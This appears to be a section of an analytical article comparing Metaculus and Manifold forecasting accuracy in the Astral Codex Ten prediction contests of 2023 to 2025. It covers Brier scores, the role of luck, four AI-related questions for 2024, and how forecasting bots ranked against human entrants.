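A Metaculus employee had already compared the two sites on 64 other questions, which an account called MetaculusBot had copied to Manifold. The employee averaged each question's Brier score over its lifetime, so the result did not depend on one day's price. Metaculus did better, scoring 0.084 to Manifold's 0.107, and was ahead on 48 of the 64 questions. If the questions were independent, a gap this consistent would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

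The questions were not entirely independent, since many were about the war in Ukraine, and the person who ran the bot had picked them by personal preference. Metaculus also had far more forecasters on average, but there was no obvious sign that either site did better on the questions where it had more forecasters. Manifold's prices were more erratic, and some went stale because nobody was trading. The comparison dates from Manifold's early days, so it can't show whether the gap lasted, but it does make luck alone a less likely explanation for Metaculus' lead in the contest.

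The forum critic cited a much larger gap, with overall Brier scores of 0.111 for Metaculus and 0.168 for Manifold. The comparison is unfair because the two scores cover different questions. James Grugett, who works at Manifold, replied that its users had created more than 130,000 markets of varying seriousness, and that questions about people's personal lives tend to score worse than questions about science. The gap on the 64 shared questions was 0.023, less than half the critic's 0.057, which suggests much of the difference comes from what people ask on each site.

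### How much one year can show

Five of the 15 best entrants of 2022 entered again in 2023. They had placed in the top 3% in 2022 but averaged the 88th percentile in 2023, or about 395th place. Alexander concluded that most winners have roughly 90th-percentile skill and that luck accounts for the rest. The sample is small and self-selected, but one would expect some drop. Alexander himself rose from the 54th percentile in 2022 to the 88th in 2023, almost level with Manifold. Places can change even more in shorter contests. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* reports that its writer came 2nd of 838 in a forecasting tournament at the end of 2023 and 552nd of 709 in the next one.

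With only fifty questions, luck can easily affect the ranking. Suppose every event has a 30% chance of happening, one forecaster always says 30%, and a rival is always ten percentage points off. Over fifty unrelated questions, the better forecaster can expect an average Brier score only 0.01 lower than the rival's, but chance typically moves the difference by about 0.013, so the rival would win more than one year in five.

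The contest's questions were also related to one another. Several were about the war in Ukraine, and other groups were about Bitcoin, Twitter or the next American election. If the fifty questions were equivalent to only 25 unrelated ones, the rival in the example would win almost three years in ten. Ryan Kupyn's victory in 2022 shows how much can depend on a single event. He thought people were underrating the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, and he adjusted his forecasts for inflation and asset prices accordingly. He wrote that without an invasion he would probably have done much worse than the average entrant.

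Manifold's fall from the 99.5th percentile to the 89th could therefore be partly due to luck in either year. Metaculus' place at the top could also be partly luck, since Manifold's markets had the same percentile a year earlier. Alexander's main conclusion was that Metaculus beats prediction markets, superforecasters and simple averages. The results on the 64 copied questions support his conclusion about prediction markets, but the contest alone would be weak evidence for so general a claim.

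## The AI questions of 2024 and 2025

Results from more years would help show whether Manifold was just unlucky in 2023, but nobody seems to have ranked the market against the entrants again. Early Manifold prices survive for three AI questions from 2024, and none of the three events happened. No mirror market on an AI question is known for 2025. The contest continued with a new host and new rules.

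### Metaculus takes over

Alexander invited Metaculus to run the 2024 contest, which did not have the two stages of the 2023 contest. Under the rules in Metaculus' *ACX 2024 Prediction Contest* (2024), entrants could revise their forecasts as often as they liked until the snapshot on 21 January. Metaculus hid its Community Prediction until 1 February, which kept entrants from copying it.

An entrant's result was the sum of their peer scores on the questions they answered. Log scores are never above 0, so if the contest had summed those instead, someone who answered nothing would have won. Skipping a question added 0 to an entrant's total, the same as a forecast exactly as good as the others' average, so entrants had reason to answer only the questions on which they expected to beat that average. Marks and Neyman had suspected that traders did well in 2022 for a similar reason, because they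 bet on what they knew about.

The 2024 prizes ran from $1,000 for first place to $200 for fifth. Metaculus noted that it splits prizes differently in its other tournaments, to fit proper scoring rules, which reward honest probabilities. Metaculus' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest* (2025) moved the deadline to 31 January and raised the prize pool from $2,500 to $10,000. A reader at Astral Codex Ten explained that the money would also go to many more people, with about $100 for each of the top 20 and around $30 for 100th place. That gives forecasters much less reason to gamble on bold answers.

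The mirror markets also had a new source, Mirrorbot, which a Manifold user called jskf described in *Automatically mirror popular questions from other platforms to Manifold*. The program launched in October 2023 and copies questions from Metaculus and Kalshi. Every four hours it checks whether the originals have resolved and settles the copies the same way. A price gap between a copy and its original could therefore no longer come from traders expecting the two sites to resolve the question differently.

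Entrants could not see the Community Prediction in January, but they could look up the Manifold price of the same question. Zvi Mowshowitz described doing this for a question outside AI, whether NASA's crewed Artemis II mission would approach the Moon in 2024. He had heard of the mission only minutes earlier and guessed 85%, then found Manifold at 17% and entered 22% on Metaculus. Metaculus withdrew the question on 10 January, after NASA postponed the flight, because keeping it would have rewarded people just for seeing the news. If many entrants did the same as Mowshowitz, the Metaculus forecast combined Manifold's prices with whatever else its users knew. Manifold traders could not learn from the Community Prediction until February, so a comparison on the snapshot date would probably have favored Metaculus.

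### Four questions for 2024

Metaculus listed 37 questions in early January, and four were about AI. Mowshowitz went through the list, first writing down a forecast without looking at any prediction market, then checking Manifold and trading a little, and finally choosing a number to enter on Metaculus. He made his forecast for one of the questions on 6 January, so his Manifold figures are about two weeks older than the snapshot. He remarked that he would not have thought to ask these AI questions, except perhaps the one about the coding contest.

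| Question | Outcome | Mowshowitz, blind | Manifold, early January | Mowshowitz, final | Metaculus, nearest to snapshot | Brier, Mowshowitz blind | Brier, Manifold | Brier, Mowshowitz final | Brier, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins a Codeforces contest | No | 10% | 16% | 10% | – | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | – |
| OpenAI describes Q-Star | No | 35% | 26% | 26% | – | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 | – |
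| Sutskever still leads Superalignment | No | 60% | 60% | – | – | 0.36 | 0.36 | – | – |
| Bill in Congress limiting language models | Yes | – | – | – | 56% | – | – | – | 0.19 |

The table omits Metaculus' published figures for the first three questions because they date from December, when little uncertainty remained. Mowshowitz gave no final number for the Sutskever question, but his blind forecast matched the market.

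On the three questions with a Manifold price, the market's average Brier score was 0.15, and the average for Mowshowitz's blind forecasts was 0.16. If he entered 60% on the Sutskever question, the average for his final forecasts was also 0.15. That question accounts for about four fifths of Manifold's total Brier score.

#### Winning on Codeforces

RyanBeck (2024) wrote *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* for Metaculus. Codeforces is a website that holds frequent programming contests. Mowshowitz put AI at about the 85th percentile of contestants at the time, and said winning would take about the 99.99th. He thought closing that gap would take far more than a year's progress, even with people filtering the AI's answers. He sold on Manifold, which lowered the price from 16% to 14%.

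He was right about the outcome, though progress was faster than he expected. On 14 September 2024, two days after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, Codeforces restricted the use of AI in its rated contests. Mirzayanov (2024), in *Rule Restricting the Use of AI*, explained that neural networks had recently struggled with the site's simplest tasks but were now performing better than ever. The rule covered both registered contestants and unofficial participants. For the rest of the year, even a very capable AI could hardly have won a rated contest openly. The Metaculus users' forecast ended the year at 0.8%. As with the programming competition of 2023, the outcome depended on the organizers as well as the technology.

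By 2026 the best AI systems match or beat the strongest human contestants at competitive programming.

#### Describing Q-Star

In November 2023, news reports described a secret OpenAI project called Q*, or Q-Star, as a possible breakthrough in reasoning. The contest question was whether OpenAI would publish information about it. Mowshowitz thought it would not take much to count as a description, but if the project was worth describing, OpenAI had good reason to keep it secret. After seeing Manifold's estimate of 26%, he decided that his own earlier estimate of 35%, made without seeing the market's, had not allowed enough for the chance that there was nothing to describe.

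Metaculus' *Will OpenAI publish information describing Q\* (Q-Star) in 2024?* (2024) resolved No, with a last Community Prediction of 2%. The baseline score was 63.3, which a constant forecast of 22% would have earned. The Community Prediction must therefore have been above 22% for part of the year, and it may have been close to Manifold's probability in January.

The mirror stood at 21% in September, according to a list of related markets beside Manifold's *Is the Q-star misterious technique claimed by openAI the same as Quiet-STaR*. If the event had been equally likely on any day, a 26% chance in early January should have fallen to about 9% by mid-September. Either traders let the price fall too slowly, a problem Mowshowitz had complained about in 2023, or they thought publication had become more likely.

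They had some reason to think so, since o1 came out that month and many people suspected that it grew out of Q-Star. But OpenAI did not use the name. Traders argued about this in another Manifold market, on whether OpenAI would release a chatbot using Q-Star. One pointed out that OpenAI's 2023 paper on the step-by-step reasoning behind o1 never mentioned Q-Star. Another replied that a chatbot could use the algorithm without anyone mentioning it. That market was Manifold's own and not a mirror, and its wording shows why similar markets can't stand in for mirrors. It could resolve YES if traders proved that a released chatbot used Q-Star, even if OpenAI never named or described the algorithm.

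#### Sutskever and the Superalignment team

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. In November 2023 he took part in the brief removal of the chief executive, Sam Altman. The criteria in Manifold's *Will Ilya Sutskever still lead OpenAI’s Superalignment team*, copied from Metaculus, required him to have a primary and active role in directing the team at the start of 2025. Renaming the team would not matter if its main responsibilities stayed the same.

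Mowshowitz treated this as almost the same question as whether Sutskever would stay at OpenAI. He guessed that Sutskever expected powerful AI soon, saw OpenAI as the place that mattered, and would therefore want to stay and work on the problem. Allowing for other ways the criteria could fail, he estimated 60%, the same as the market price.

A trader posted an interview of 17 January, before the snapshot, in which Altman told the news site Axios that he was not sure of Sutskever's exact status at the company. If this news lowered the price to 45%, for example, the market's Brier score on the snapshot date would be 0.20 instead of 0.36. That would improve Manifold's average over the three questions by about 0.05, ten times the gap between Manifold's average and Mowshowitz's final one.

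Sutskever left on 14 May 2024, as Metz (2024) reported in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. The team dissolved three days later, according to *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*. The question stayed open because he could in theory have returned before January, though the team he would have had to lead no longer existed. In December his probability was still 5% on the mirror, compared with 1% on Metaculus' *Will Ilya Sutskever still lead OpenAI’s Superalignment team*. Locked-up mana probably explains the extra four points on Manifold.

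#### A bill in Congress

Mowshowitz counted only 36 questions and asked readers to find the missing one. A Metaculus employee told him it was about whether a member of Congress would introduce legislation limiting the use of large language models. His list is the main record of the early prices, and it has no price for this question.

Metaculus' *Will a member of the United States Congress introduce legislation* (2024) resolved Yes on 19 March, with a last Community Prediction of 56%. That forecast was made at most eight weeks after the snapshot, so it is the only one of the four Metaculus figures worth scoring against the January entries. The same question about the previous year, Metaculus' *Will a member of the United States Congress introduce legislation* (2022), had resolved No, so 56% may not have been too low, even though a single member can introduce a bill and the bill need not pass.

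### The missing rematch

After Metaculus beat Manifold in 2023, a Manifold user opened a market on whether the result would be different in 2024. The user promised to settle it by Alexander's analysis, or by the next best thing if he did not write one. Traders gave Manifold an 18% chance. Only 17 people traded, for a total of M476, so the price is a rough guide at best. The market was still unresolved in June 2025, five months after the contest ended.

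Alexander normally named the previous year's winners when he announced a new contest. In Astral Codex Ten's *Try The 2025 ACX/Metaculus Forecasting Contest*, he wrote that the 2024 results had complications and that Metaculus had asked him to wait. None of Alexander, Metaculus or Manifold seems to have since published a comparison of the two sites for 2024.

Someone could probably still make one, because the mirrors have "ACX 2024" in their titles and both sites keep a history of their forecasts. They would need to choose the date carefully. Metaculus took the contest snapshot on 21 January, but its question pages give 1 February as the time for spot scoring, which scores the forecasts standing at a single moment. Forecasts from the later date would reflect eleven more days of news.

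### The 2025 questions

Alexander had also hoped to compare Metaculus with Polymarket in the 2025 contest, because he believed Polymarket usually did worse and wanted to prove it. He said in the same announcement that the American election and the federal authorities' pursuit of Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, had prevented this. The 2025 contest therefore began without any planned market comparison.

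Alexander and Metaculus chose questions that were clear enough to judge fairly but interesting to most readers, and Alexander joked that nobody would have to forecast "AI benchmark #44523". AI was still one of the advertised subjects. The closest thing to an AI question in the Entropic Thoughts retrospective is whether a rationalist, an effective altruist or an AI safety researcher would appear on Joe Rogan's podcast before 2026. One did, and the retrospective's writer scored much worse than the community. He had underestimated how many people Rogan talks to, and perhaps how common AI safety researchers were becoming. Neither Alexander's posts nor the retrospective gives a full list of the AI questions and their outcomes.

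Manifold copied at least one question from the 2025 contest, but it was about health care. *Will major components of the Affordable Care Act be repealed or curtailed* used the Metaculus criteria, under which Congress had to weaken at least three of six listed parts of the law for a YES resolution. Traders could bet mana or sweepcash, which they could exchange for real money, but only four people used sweepcash. Manifold then closed its sweepcash business and resolved the sweepcash side of the market at 25% in February 2025, ten months before the deadline. The 25% is a partial resolution and doesn't show what happened to the law.

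There are no AI mirrors to score for 2025, so the best available measure of that year's crowd is its performance on the whole contest. Entropic Thoughts reports a Brier score of 0.17 for the community forecast on the 32 yes/no questions with a definite outcome. A well-calibrated forecaster who gave every event either a 22% or a 78% chance could expect the same score. The writer, who scored 0.21, called the community's result very impressive, though his own forecast was closer to the outcome on 13 of the 32 questions.

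This 0.17 is not comparable with Manifold's 0.19 on the AI questions of 2023, because the questions were different, which can affect scores a lot. According to the retrospective, the community scored about 0.07 in Vox's contest for the same year, which shared some questions with the ACX contest but was easier overall.

### Bots and the number of entrants

Alexander was most looking forward to seeing how forecasting bots, AI programs that make their own predictions, would rank against his best readers. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419*, he reported that the bot GreeneiBot2 came 9th out of 2,975 participants and that another, metac-o1+asknews, came 11th. Peter Wildeford, a well-known forecaster, won the contest.

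The thread doesn't give the year of "last year's" contest, but it must be 2025. Alexander added that it was too late to enter the 2026 contest, which closed on 17 January 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*.

Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* gives a much higher count for the same contest, more than 4,500 forecasters, and Entropic Thoughts gives its writer's place as 218th of 4,557. Most likely, the smaller number covers people with forecasts in place at the snapshot, while the larger one includes everyone who forecast at any time in the year. Metaculus warned in 2024 that the leaderboard on its site did not show the contest ranking.

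The figures for 2024 fit this explanation. An Astral Codex Ten reader put the number of participants at 1,300 to 1,400, while the retrospective gives 2,087. The smaller count is about 65% of the larger in both years. The same reader, writing while the 2025 contest was open, expected a little over 3,000 entrants, which is close to 2,975.

When Metaculus took over, participation by the smaller count fell by more than half from about 3,755 in 2023, then recovered most of the loss. Several readers complained in 2025 that they had to register and that the site was hard to use on a phone. These problems may have put people off in 2024 as well.

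Ninth place put GreeneiBot2 in the top 0.3% of entrants. Two bots finishing in the top 11 would be surprising if bots were no better than the average entrant, though one might do well by chance if enough entered. Even if 100 bots of average skill had entered, the chance of two or more finishing that high would be only about 5%. It would be somewhat higher if the bots used similar models and tended to be right about the same questions.

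Elsewhere, GreeneiBot2 came third in Metaculus' bot tournament for the last quarter of 2024, according to *AI Forecasting Benchmark*. The Community Prediction would have come second in that tournament. Alexander mentioned research suggesting that bots would overtake human forecasters in late 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which draws on Metaculus' own results and about 80 outside papers, blogs and benchmarks, found professional forecasters still ahead.
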